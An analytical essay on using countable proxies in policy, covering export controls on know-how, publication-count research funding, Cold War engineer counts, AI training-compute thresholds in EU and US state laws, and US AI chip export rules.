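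The administration defined the restricted plants by numerical thresholds. They made processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. The rule also used nationality as a proxy for know-how. It covered an American who did routine maintenance, but not a Taiwanese or South Korean engineer who knew how to run the whole process. Officials could enforce it because nationality is much easier to check than know-how.

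### Two readings of the record

Critics of policy that favours what can be counted can draw much of their argument from this history. Experts told the government that know-how mattered most, Congress agreed, and officials then went back to controlling a list of items with units. Bucy's task force claimed that officials were neglecting the more important means of control, and a claim of bias needs evidence of that kind. But nobody showed that stricter control of know-how would have worked better. There were also good reasons for a list. A company that can face criminal penalties must be able to find out whether it needs a licence. The task force itself wanted criteria simple enough for computers to help screen applications, and suggested answering 90% of applications within ten days.

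Defenders of countable rules can argue that controlling know-how harms universities. A customs inspector can open a crate and compare its contents with a list. To control know-how, officials must watch conversations, courses and careers without knowing which of them matter, and cautious people will then keep quiet about more than the law forbids. A limit on milling machines reduces their makers' sales but does not affect seminars. This is a good reason to prefer controls on goods, even if goods are a poorer proxy for military strength than know-how.

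The objection is weaker for the transfers the task force considered most dangerous. A joint venture or a ready-to-run factory involves contracts, payments and years of visits, so officials can find it almost as easily as a shipment of machines. Most of the harm to open science came from restrictions on papers and conferences, and foreign governments probably learned much less from those than from joint ventures and factories.

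### Withholding know-how and building it

All these controls were meant to stop someone from learning. A government that trains its own engineers has an easier task, because it doesn't have to define know-how precisely or catch anyone passing it on. Its mistakes also do less harm, since a bad training course wastes money, while a badly drafted control can put a researcher in prison.

Bucy's task force advocated export controls, but it considered vigorous research at home just as important for keeping a lead. The two aims can conflict, because a rule that keeps foreign researchers out of a laboratory also deprives it of their skills. Krige and Daniels argue that the United States needs more science graduates and new sources of foreign talent to benefit fully from its chip controls.

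The diffuse measures that critics want for AI safety, such as better training and a readiness to report faults, mostly build know-how rather than withhold it. The failure of the critical technologies list is therefore weak evidence against these measures. Sellers can't take know-how back once they have exported it. That permanence is a drawback in exports but an advantage when laboratories learn to test their models carefully, at least while the people who learned this stay.

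## Publication counts and graduate counts in science funding

Governments build know-how mostly by paying for research and training. They can't directly measure the quality of research or the skill of a workforce, so they have often counted papers and graduates instead.

### Paying universities by the paper

In 1995 the Australian government began counting publications when it divided research money among universities. Since the start of the decade it had used a formula that was at first based only on universities' outside income. The new version counted papers without regard to quality, so a university received as much for a routine paper in an obscure journal as for a breakthrough in *Nature*.

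This formula became a standard warning about paying for numbers, largely because of Linda Butler, a researcher at the Australian National University. Her paper *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) reported that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of scientific journals, had risen 25% in a decade. But the papers' relative impact, which is Australia's share of the world's citations divided by its share of papers, had declined. Among 11 OECD countries, Australia fell from sixth place on this measure in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening. Butler blamed a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding depended on the number of papers and few people asked how good they were.

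In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, Butler (2004) sorted journals into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles, and tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

| Journals, by citation rate | Change from 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change from 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
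| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

A university can publish more good papers while the average quality of its papers falls. Suppose it has 100 papers in top journals and 100 in bottom ones, and the number in top journals grows by 28% while the number in bottom journals grows by 100%. It now has 28 more papers in top journals, but their share of its output has dropped from 50% to 39%.

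Butler checked some other explanations. Hospitals and government laboratories, which the formula did not cover, showed no similar change. New universities produced less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers were growing no faster than before.

### Do the dates fit?

The growth in papers during the late 1990s fits the formula well, but the fall in Australia's citation rank does not. Australia had already fallen to tenth by 1993, the year universities began reporting their publications to the government and two years before publications entered the formula.

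The critics who reanalysed the case raised a similar objection, arguing that Butler's data came too early to judge the policy, as Purnell (2019) recounts in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*. Butler replied in 2017 that universities had known about the changes and responded well before they took effect. Universities could plausibly have responded a year or two early, especially since the 1996 payments depended on papers published in 1993 and 1994, but this is a much less plausible explanation for a decline that began in 1988. In that year the government also started turning colleges with little research capacity into universities, which could have lowered the average for a while whatever the formula rewarded. Butler's broader claim about a culture of evaluation is harder to refute because it is harder to date.

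The incentive was also small at first. A paper earned a university A$761 in 1996 and A$1,089 in 2000, the last year of Butler's data. By 2002, after the government had greatly expanded the share of funding it distributed by formula, a paper earned A$3,307. Butler reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it, so the early payments may have mattered more than their size suggests.

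Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Australia had increased both its share of papers and their quality. When they reconstructed Butler's own data, they also struggled to find the decline. They concluded that any effect of paying for output on quality was positive.

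Butler objected that her critics, unlike her, had treated papers in low-impact journals as low-quality papers. According to *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023), Ben Martin discussed the dispute in *When social scientists disagree* (2017) and thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. Gareev and Peker's own data, from Russian regions between 2009 and 2021, help explain how the two sides could disagree. As Butler would expect, regions that published more per researcher tended to have a smaller share of their papers in top journals. But their papers also tended to receive more citations for their field, which fits her critics' view.

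The longer series is better evidence of what happened to Australian research, and it weighs heavily against citing Australia as proof that counting papers ruins science. It is weaker evidence that the formula improved research, which may have got better for other reasons. The case still supports the narrower claim that universities published much more once papers earned them money, and that their output grew fastest where publishing was probably easiest.

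### Better counts, and counts that nobody drops

Some governments have tried to avoid this by counting more selectively. From 1989, Spain paid researchers bonuses for papers in roughly the top third of journals in their field, and the number of Spanish papers in indexed journals rose well above its earlier trend. Norway gave universities more credit for publishing in better outlets. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations and evaluation, reports that Norway had no fall in impact or shift towards weaker journals. But *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), a reply by two of Butler's critics, argues that the evidence doesn't show Norway's formula worked better than Australia's.

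Indonesia's experience suggests that what counts as a paper matters. Its 2012 and 2014 guidelines encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources but did not distinguish between journal articles and conference papers, which are usually quicker to publish. Purnell found that conference papers then made up a larger share of output in Indonesia than in any other South East Asian country, and far more than the global norm. Later guidelines gave journal articles slightly more weight.

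In 1999 an Australian ministerial discussion paper said that counting publications in the university funding formula had probably increased the volume of papers "at the expense of quality", and proposed removing the count. The universities' vice-chancellors objected that no other measure of quality met all the requirements of a funding formula. They also had money at stake, since more than half the universities, particularly smaller ones, got an above-average share of their formula funding from publications. The government gave in, and publications stayed in the formula until 2017. This is fairly good evidence that a measure can stay in use after officials lose confidence in it, although the officials may have been wrong to lose confidence if van den Besselaar and colleagues are right about quality.

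Publication counts have become less informative because researchers increasingly write together. If five scientists each write one paper and add the other four as co-authors, each can list five papers, although the group has produced only five. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of early-career researchers, concludes that raw counts no longer adequately measure what an individual produces. The h-index, which combines a researcher's papers and citations into one number, has the same defect. Evaluators who rely on such figures may reward people for joining large networks.

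Some researchers go further and buy papers from "paper mills", businesses that sell authorship of fake research. Reese Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling about every year and a half. Pressure to publish is an obvious motive, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the growth that pressure causes. *More Papers, Not More Output* cautions against assuming that researchers respond passively to incentives. Most researchers probably care about the integrity of their work, and may compromise it only as a last resort.

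### Counting Soviet engineers

American scientists in the early Cold War had good reason to want their numbers counted. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who served on the Atomic Energy Commission, described scientific manpower as a commodity of war that the country should stockpile and ration, as it had recently done with rubber and petrol. The obvious next step was to compare the number of American scientists with the number of Soviet ones.

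In a lecture at MIT, the historian David Kaiser (2020) traced the most famous comparison of Soviet and American graduate counts to studies by Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT. Both men had trained as engineers in the Soviet Union before emigrating, and the CIA secretly paid for part of their work. Both warned readers not to compare the totals directly, and Korol refused to print the two countries' enrolments side by side. Many Soviet engineers went into administration, and their training could be extremely narrow. For example, a student might specialise in one of 11 branches of non-ferrous metallurgy.

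Other people made the comparison anyway, and concluded that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many graduates in engineering and applied science as the United States. The United States had three times as many full-time students as the Soviet Union, but only a third more once evening and correspondence students were included. About three-quarters of Soviet students took science or engineering, compared with a quarter of American students. That works out to about 2.25 Soviet students in science or engineering for every American one.

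The Soviet lead disappears if we count only full-time students and assume the same split between subjects. There were three full-time American students for every Soviet one, and a quarter of three is the same as three-quarters of one. The lead therefore came from part-time students, many of whom held factory jobs and studied at night. Some took organic chemistry by post, with one instructor for every 80 students.

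The measured gap between Soviet and American graduates varied widely with the definition used. According to Time, DeWitt found that the Soviet Union was turning out twice as many engineers as the United States and three times as many physicians. The CIA's *Scientific Manpower Resources of the USSR* predicted about 155,000 Soviet science graduates in 1960 and 126,000 American ones, a lead of only 23%.

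Kaiser considers the "two to three times" figure hype that officials and journalists took out of context and repeated widely. He compares the resulting boom in physics training to a speculative bubble. But when DeWitt published a later book on Soviet education, The Harvard Crimson reported that he claimed the same ratio himself.

### Whether the number brought the money

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower met his scientific advisers within weeks, and in September 1958 he signed the National Defense Education Act. The act authorised about $1 billion over four years for programmes including student loans, graduate fellowships and school equipment. This looks like a clear case of the government funding something diffuse, the education of scientists, because somebody had attached a number to it.

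The order of events makes this less clear. DeWitt's ratio had been circulating since 1955, and a House member had already called for federal money to expand science departments and fund scholarships in a document the 84th U.S. Congress printed before Sputnik. Supporters had a number and a proposal, but they had no law until the satellite caused widespread alarm.

Physics had also gained far more funding without any count of Soviet graduates. Kaiser cites the historian Paul Forman's finding that American funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1954, the year before DeWitt's first study, 98% of that money came from defence-related agencies. These agencies had seen physicists build radar and the atomic bomb, which presumably persuaded them more than enrolment figures would have.

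The count probably had more influence on what the money was for. It recast anxiety about Soviet science as a gap in numbers that fellowships could close, even though nobody knew how many scientists the United States needed. In September 1958, the month of the act, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* pointed out that demand for engineers had recently fallen and that there was little solid information about what employers needed.

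Universities trained the extra scientists, and the number of departments offering physics doctorates doubled between the late 1950s and the peak around 1970. The number of new physics doctorates then collapsed, far more sharply than in other fields. Counting graduates also did little to widen the search for talent. Women's share of undergraduate physics degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to about 4% in the decades after the war, while officials worried about a shortage of physicists.

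### Shortages that did not arrive

*Falling Behind?* (2014), by the demographer Michael Teitelbaum, describes this as one of five rounds of alarm, boom and bust in American science since the Second World War. In a later round, during the 1980s, analysts at the National Science Foundation predicted a shortfall of 675,000 scientists and engineers over about two decades.

The analysts reached this figure by noting that the number of 22-year-olds was about to fall. If the same share of them took science and engineering degrees, there would be fewer graduates each year than in the mid-1980s, and the analysts added up the yearly differences. The total would be a shortage only if employers kept wanting as many graduates as before, and the analysts had not estimated demand. In the early 1990s the Cold War ended, the economy went into recession, and many new scientists struggled to find work. A House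 subcommittee investigated the forecast in 1992.

An early version of *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, published by the National Academies in 2005, made a mistake very similar to the one in the Soviet comparison. It said that China had graduated about 600,000 engineers in a year, India 350,000 and the United States 70,000. Researchers at Duke University found that the Chinese and Indian figures included people with two- or three-year qualifications, while the American figure did not. When they counted only bachelor's degrees, and included computing in all three countries, they got about 352,000 for China, 137,000 for the United States and 112,000 for India.

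Congress nonetheless drew on the report when it passed the America COMPETES Act of 2007, one of the science authorisations it later underfunded. So a poor number can help secure a law or a promise of money for a diffuse policy lever, particularly when people are already alarmed, but it is less reliable for getting the money paid. Students who act on such a number also risk more than the official who published it, because they may spend six years on a doctorate because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

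### Paying scientists who may fail

Funders can try to change how scientists work without paying them for any particular output. The economist Gustavo Manso has argued that the best contract for encouraging innovation tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success, because people who must show results soon stick to methods they know. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing two ways of funding American biologists.

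The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, funds individual scientists for five years, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first renewal. Investigators it doesn't renew get about two more years of reduced support. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research in the US, supports a defined project for three to five years. Scientists whose project has failed will find it hard to renew the grant.

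HHMI chooses scientists who are already outstanding, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 other biologists who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH grants. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier publications, citations and other characteristics, and gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the investigators. Then they compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

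Judging by the comparison, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. Their research also moved into newer topics. They published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than the investigator's least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign of greater risk-taking. But since total output rose by 39%, the share of papers that flopped barely changed.

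The comparison can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of everything else that came with an appointment. HHMI investigators also received more money and prestige, which make it easier to recruit good students and perhaps to attract citations. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't show in publication records. The results concern an elite of biologists, so they are weak evidence of whether an average laboratory would use the same freedom well.

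Even so, advocates of diffuse levers usually lack this kind of evidence. Azoulay and colleagues used citation counts to evaluate a funding scheme that did not pay investigators per citation, so the investigators had less reason to distort the counts. HHMI could also rely on its reviewers' judgement more easily than a public agency can, because it has its own endowment and doesn't have to defend each choice to Congress. To isolate the effect of longer funding, a public funder could give equally rated applicants the same annual budget and choose at random which of them get seven years instead of three.

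## How well training compute tracks danger

Australian universities changed their behaviour once papers earned them money. But a count of training compute can become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities even if no developer tries to get round it, because engineers keep learning to build the same abilities with fewer calculations. This matters because several laws use the count to decide which AI developers have special safety duties.

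### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release, report critical incidents within 15 days; more if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
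| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Similar, with independent audits for large developers | Takes effect January 2027; many duties start in 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Tell the government about training runs, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |

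A developer above the European threshold can try to rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and give its own estimate of the compute, along with its method. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

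California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

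The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and tiers, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order lasted less than 15 months, but others have since adopted the figure. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed using it in federal law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes their discussion draft, which would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less and block state laws on model development for three years.

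### A cheap first test

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a cheap first test for deciding which models need more expensive ones, much as doctors screen patients. Compute is linked to danger in three steps, each of them loose. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more danger, both because people can misuse them and because more people come to rely on the model.

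But compute is still easier to estimate early, and easier for outsiders to verify, than the alternatives. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold exempts small companies and covers only a few rich ones.

On this view, crossing a compute threshold should bring a developer to regulators' attention, and tests of the model would then determine which precautions the developer must take. Most rules about AI would not depend on compute. Matteo Pistillo and co-authors take a similar position, according to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*. They consider thresholds practical, but accept that regulators also need capability tests and monitoring after release.

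A screening test can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. A false alarm makes the developer run some evaluations and write some reports, but a dangerous model that is missed may never undergo this more expensive testing, because its developer has few or no duties.

### Dangers the thresholds miss

Suppose the compute needed for an ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 5 × 10^25 after one year, 2.5 × 10^25 after two and 1.25 × 10^25 after three. The third-year figure is still just above the European threshold but far below the American ones.

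The real rate may be faster. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in predicting text had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, or 1.7 × 10^25 if each halving took 14 months. Their data ended in 2023, and predicting text is not the same as being dangerous, so these figures give only a rough idea of how fast today's thresholds are becoming outdated.

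DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, outperformed Meta's largest Llama 3 model on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its parameters for each, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that the richest developers use the better algorithms too. A new danger will therefore usually appear first in a model above the threshold, and regulators will have some time before smaller developers can reproduce it. If the compute required for an ability starts at 10^26 FLOP and halves every eight months, it will stay above the European threshold for about 27 months but drop below the American ones almost at once. A government could use that time to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on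 dangerous materials, but it can't count on the threshold to keep later models with the same ability under supervision.

Developers can shorten this period by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but that may not be much. Suppose a developer uses Meta's 405-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the training takes 4.8 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the European threshold, unless officials also count the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the original. The small model would lack some of the large one's abilities, but it might still have the dangerous ones.

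New York's original AI safety law covered distilled models, but legislators left them out of the final version, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. CSIS points out that a rule naming distillation could have missed small, powerful models built with other techniques.

Specialised systems are left out for a different reason. When Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The law he signed a year later applies only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a model built solely to design proteins falls outside it however much compute its developer used. The legislature acknowledged part of this gap in the law, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.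 Biden's order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but California and New York did not adopt it.

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model finds a working cyberattack in 5% of independent attempts, a hundred attempts will produce at least one 99% of the time. Repeated attempts help only where somebody can check which ones succeeded, but this is often easy with cyberattacks.

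None of this extra calculation counts towards a training threshold. Ansari compared the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute. California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model count only the compute used for training and later modifications. The gap is smaller for the largest models, because their developers must report serious incidents whenever they occur, including when a model has been reasoning for days. It lies mainly below the threshold, where a company can use as much inference compute as it likes without triggering any of these duties.

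Governments could also try to count inference. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But none would be adequate against a capable state running its own models. Recording individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does.

Sara Hooker foresaw much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which called compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Two months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon released similar models. Heim and Koessler objected that Hooker had overlooked the limited purpose of thresholds. Developments since 2024 support Hooker's view of the technology, but they don't refute Heim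 and Koessler, because a filter that misses many later models can still be useful if it catches the first dangerous one.

### Whether anyone can check the total

Much of the case for compute rests on outsiders being able to verify it, and so far they mostly can't. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent way to confirm a compute total or detect an undeclared training run.

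Data-centre operators hold billing records that would help, but Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, so their records would not be an independent check. Readings from counters built into chips would be harder to falsify. Ansari cites estimates that these counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them.

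Public counts of large models show how little outsiders know. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 more above 10^25. Yet *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) had put the number above 10^25 at roughly 30 a year earlier. CSIS may have counted only models still on the market.

Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, although its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. The most likely explanation is that outsiders lacked the information to estimate its compute. California's law does little to help, because it depends on a model's training compute but doesn't require developers to include that figure in their public reports. New York's law doesn't require it either.

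A legislature could address these weaknesses by requiring developers to disclose their totals confidentially and letting inspectors compare them with electricity and hardware records. Making the total a better proxy for danger would be much harder.

### A growing number of alarms

Bigger budgets and cheaper chips push more models over a fixed threshold, even as better algorithms let dangerous models fall below it. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed it. They assumed that compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 40% of it (30% from 2027) would go to training models for release, and that developers would divide this between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023.

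| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Each year adds more models than the one before. The forecast is only a rough guide to regulators' workload, since it includes models that developers may never offer in Europe, and perhaps image and video generators that the AI Act may not cover. It also leaves out modified versions of existing models, some of which might count. But the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If there were 165 models, there would be more than four per staff member.

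Whether these would be needless alarms depends on what makes a model dangerous. If compute requirements halve every year, a developer with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 can build what would have taken 3.2 × 10^26 in 2023. That model will be unremarkable for its time, but it may still be able to help someone make a weapon. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, the Commission will have more models to examine because more are dangerous. But if the danger comes mainly from models being ahead of society's defences, most of the 165 will be harmless and the Commission will waste its time examining them.

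### Which way to move the number

This disagreement about danger explains why people who accept compute thresholds disagree on whether to raise or lower them. Heim and Koessler give one reason to lower a threshold, which is that better algorithms let smaller training runs produce the same abilities. They also give two reasons to raise it: evidence that models just above it are safe, and the arrival of developers who can't easily afford to comply. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. Raising it would roughly halve the number of models above the threshold in 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's central forecast.

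Raising the compute threshold flags fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Regulators can reduce both errors only by measuring something that tracks danger more closely than compute does.

One proposal is to tie the compute threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year would use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and that this number would grow little through 2028. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold would rise with the industry's budgets.

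Suppose such a threshold starts at exactly the compute needed for some dangerous ability. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold will rise with them and be 64 times higher after three years. If the compute needed for the ability halves each year, it will fall to one-eighth of its original level over the same period. Developers could then build the dangerous model with 1/512 of the compute that triggers the rule. American officials similarly raised the speed limit on exported computers to follow the market. Raising a limit this way makes sense only if the original danger has become less serious, perhaps because defences have improved.

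A relative threshold is also harder to check. Companies seldom disclose the size of their largest training runs, so a developer can't tell how its own runs compare. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and publish a new fixed threshold each year, which is probably the most practical form of the idea.

### Testing the model instead

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, and would catch a small model that can do harm, however its developer built it. But experts still disagree about which tests to trust. The AI Act requires developers to use methods "reflecting the state of the art", and Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that scientists have not agreed what those are.

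Using tests to decide who must comply also creates a bad incentive. A developer can get a low score on a dangerous-capability test by testing half-heartedly, whereas staying below a compute threshold usually means giving up some capability. Inspectors with access to the model could repeat the test, but they would need to be at least as good as the developer at drawing out what the model can do.

California's law handles this by requiring large developers to write their own capability thresholds and follow them. Outsiders can check whether a company followed its rules, but such a check is of limited use if the rules were lax.

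American officials noticed a danger in Mythos that no compute threshold had measured, but they had no agreed test for it, so developers could not have predicted from a published rule how the government would respond. The White House considered making developers prove that their models were safe, then settled in June 2026 for a voluntary programme. That same month, according to CSIS, it used export controls to bar anyone who wasn't an American citizen from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

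### Regulating the company instead

Rules can also apply to companies above a certain size, measured by revenue. Accountants already audit revenue, and a developer knows last year's figure before it starts training. If the rules covered all of a large company's models, they would include those that are distilled, specialised or run with a lot of compute, which training-compute thresholds miss.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a young company can build, though. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without releasing a product. The federal draft would exempt such a company even if it trained the largest model in the world. Spending is a better measure. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would cover developers who had spent over $5 million in compute on one model and $100 million on all their models in the previous 12 months. Tax inspectors could check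 those sums about as well as anyone can check FLOP. But no rule based on company size would cover a small group that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards.

Legislators can combine these measures, and the result depends heavily on whether a law requires all of them to be met or only one. California imposes its heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. The European Union covers models that exceed its compute threshold or that the Commission designates for other reasons, which catches more dangers if the Commission has the staff to find them. The European design is better at avoiding missed dangers, which are probably the more harmful error.

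California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere, the views of interested parties, and much the same practical criteria as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses, namely timing, simplicity and outside verification. The department must also keep the law's purposes in view, but nothing on the list requires it to consider how many dangerous models a definition would miss. If it follows the list closely, it will fault capability tests for being late, complicated and disputed, and will have little reason to count the dangers that training compute leaves out.

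## Limits on AI chip exports since 2022

Thresholds for training compute don't apply to a Chinese developer that offers nothing in Europe or the United States. American officials have tried to hold such developers back by restricting the chips they can buy. The officials have rewritten the restrictions several times since October 2022, partly because chip companies kept designing chips that complied with them.

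### How the rules define a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and said that officials would refuse most applications. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Officials calculated processing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, and set the limit at 4,800. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit on data exchange as 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed seemed important because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

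Under the October 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met two conditions. It had to exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both, since it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992. Nvidia therefore made the A800 for China, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal. Officials came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

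A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed from the definition but kept the limit of 4,800, as DIGITIMES noted, and renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP). The A800, at 4,992 TPP, now needed a licence, as the A100 did.

With that limit alone, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several weak ones. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) explains that the bureau discouraged this by adding a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If Nvidia had cut it into thirds, each piece would have had the same density and a TPP of 1,664, and would still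 have needed a licence. Quarters would not have needed one, because each would have had a TPP of 1,248.

The bureau also controlled a band of slower chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, the band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside the band.

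| Chip | TPP | Data exchange with other chips | Density | Licence under 2022 rule? | Licence under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but read its memory faster than the H100 did. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was poor for training but rather good for answering users' queries. TPP leaves out memory, as MTOPS did in the 1990s.

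Officials corrected their first mistake by dropping the connection speed after one year, whereas they took more than five years to abandon MTOPS after experts had rejected it. But Chinese companies could buy A800s throughout that year. The bureau had justified issuing the 2022 rule without notice by arguing that even a six-month delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile.

### Quotas, then sales for a share

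Restricted chips could still reach China through other countries. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule extending its limits to most of the world. Close allies got easy access, and officials would refuse sales to hostile countries. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) over three years, enough for about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, the values that training produces.

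The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the quotas. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department complained of burdens on American industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss the misuse that the quotas were supposed to prevent.

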